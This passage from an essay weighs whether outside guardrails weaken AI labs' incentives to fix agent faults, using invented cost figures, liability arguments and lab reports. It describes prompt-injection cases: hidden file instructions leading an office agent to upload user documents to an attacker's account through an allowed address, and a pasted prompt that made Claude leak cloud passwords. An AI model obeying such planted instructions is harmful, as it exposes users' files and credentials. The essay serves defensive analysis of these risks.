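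| Share of accidents missed by the fix that the guardrail also misses | Risk with both | Harm above which both are worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 0.25% | $1.6 million |
| 50% | 0.50% | $2.4 million |
| 75% | 0.75% | $4.8 million |
| 100% | 1.00% | Never |

Buyers need to know what share of the attacks that fool the agent also fool the guardrail. A tester can measure this by running both on the same set of attacks. A vendor's detection rate isn't enough, because a detector that catches 98% of attacks adds little if the agent would have ignored those attacks anyway.

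### How a guardrail can weaken a liable lab's incentive

Making the lab pay for accidents doesn't always give it enough reason to build the fix. If the lab bears the whole $1 million loss, the fix saves it $30,000 a year without a guardrail, but only $7,500 if the retailer already has one, perhaps because an auditor or insurer wanted it. Both savings exceed the fix's $5,000 cost, so the lab builds it either way. If the harm is $500,000, the fix saves $15,000 without a guardrail and $3,750 with one, so the lab leaves it out when the retailer has a guardrail. A guardrail has this effect on a fully liable lab whenever the harm is between about $167,000 and $667,000.

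The effect is stronger when the companies share the loss, as they often would after a lawsuit. Suppose the lab and the retailer each pay half of a $1 million loss. The fix saves the lab $15,000 if the retailer has no guardrail but only $3,750 if it has one. Likewise, the guardrail saves the retailer $15,000 without the fix and $3,750 with it. Each company will therefore act only if the other doesn't.

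The result then depends on who acts first. If the lab acts first, the total cost is $15,000, of which it pays $10,000. If the retailer gets nervous and buys a guardrail first, the total is $22,000, but the lab pays only $5,000. The lab therefore has a reason to wait. A slow schedule for safety work and a web page advising customers to add their own controls would have much the same effect, even if the lab didn't intend it.

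A lab with more customers can also spread the cost of a fix over more deployments. A $50 million fix costs $5,000 per deployment if it serves 10,000 deployments, but only $500 if it serves 100,000. At $500, a fully liable lab would build the fix for any harm above about $67,000, even if every customer had a guardrail. Guardrails are therefore more likely to discourage a small tool vendor from fixing a fault in a specialised product than to discourage the biggest labs from fixing common faults.

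All of these figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The model also leaves out reputation, which can make a lab care about accidents it doesn't pay for.

### Evidence that outside controls let vendors do less

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with a more general model. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, specialists adapt it to particular fields, and each chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. A weak safety rule imposed only on the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. In one worked case with three fields, this happens in two of them. Rules that also cover the general-purpose company avoid the problem. The paper is theoretical and addresses regulation, not guardrails, but a rule requiring only deployers to buy guardrails would be similar to the specialist-only rule that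 can backfire in the model.

The labs openly leave some precautions to their customers. At a 2025 conference, OpenAI's Matin described safeguards against misalignment in large-scale deployment as a responsibility shared by OpenAI and the organisations that adopt agents, according to a summary by AI Engineer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a more concrete example from Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic first ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine, a sealed computer simulated in software. It later moved them outside because they were hard to audit inside the machine and some needed to reach other programs, and it left administrators to decide which ones to enable. After the change, a bad choice by an administrator could do more damage.

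Neither statement proves that the labs are neglecting their models. Anthropic also reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. It concludes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". The NCSC, which doesn't sell models, believes the same, though a lab that wanted to shift blame might also say this.

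The labs also apply outside controls to their own agents. OpenAI (2026) says it runs its coding agent, Codex, inside a sandbox, blocks some websites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and sets limits that its employees can't override. Because OpenAI uses these controls itself, its advice that customers use them looks less like an excuse for not building safety into the agent.

Outside controls may have a larger effect on how much companies let agents do. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that safety depends on how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine. It credits better safeguards and training, and adds that a tight perimeter lets users relax their oversight. Claude Code's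 sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. That is a reasonable trade, because users had been approving about 93% of the requests and paying less attention to each. But if a sandbox halves the damage from each accident and the company then runs four times as many agents, total damage doubles.

### Evidence that they reveal failures

The opposing view is that controls and logs expose failures, and that customers then demand safer products. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest recent example. In limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and used them to improve the model's alignment. Defenders of outside controls hope for this process, but OpenAI both built and deployed the model, so its findings went straight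 to the people who could change it.

Anthropic describes failures that led it to change the product around the model. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the product needs to reach. Anthropic added a second filter that accepts only requests with that session's own access key. In another test, a colleague tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud passwords in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop this, since nothing marked an instruction from the user as suspicious.

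An independent guardrail doesn't automatically create this kind of feedback. When the retailer's proxy blocks a $5,000 refund, the retailer loses nothing and nobody complains, so the lab may never hear about a failure that an accident would have exposed. OpenAI studies Codex logs to learn how often its own sandbox blocks an action, but an outside vendor's log normally stays with the customer. The vendor could pool its customers' logs and publish how often each lab's agents attempt forbidden actions. That would help with Akerlof's problem, though guardrail vendors would lose business if every model became safe, so they have more reason to publicise failures than improvements.

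Even a known failure may not be enough to make a vendor fix the problem. Railway began delaying deletions only after the PocketOS accident, although a customer had complained earlier. Some failures also need a repair whether or not a guardrail is in place. Microsoft, while promoting its toolkit, acknowledged that serious bugs in MCP software must be patched in the software itself.

Feedback is better documented than displacement, but almost all the evidence for it comes from labs monitoring their own products. The evidence for displacement is mostly theory and one ambiguous survey of websites. Displacement still seems more likely where an independent vendor supplies the guardrail, the lab sees none of the logs and the customer bears most of the loss. Much of the present market fits these conditions.

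Courts could change the last of those conditions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the summaries themselves. A lab would be making a similar defence if it argued that its customers should have bought a guardrail. Schneier, a security expert, thinks it would be good if liability forced Google to invest until such errors were very rare.

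Rules can also avoid favouring the guardrail. The card industry's original rule let a company buy a firewall instead of having its code reviewed, while its current rule requires this kind of control however good the code is. In the example with a $1 million harm, requiring both precautions would cost $19,500, which is less than the guardrail alone but $4,500 more than the fix. A rule that capped the yearly risk at 1% would allow the cheapest solution. But someone would have to measure the risk, and the rule would have to bind the lab, because a deployer acting alone could meet it only by buying the guardrail.
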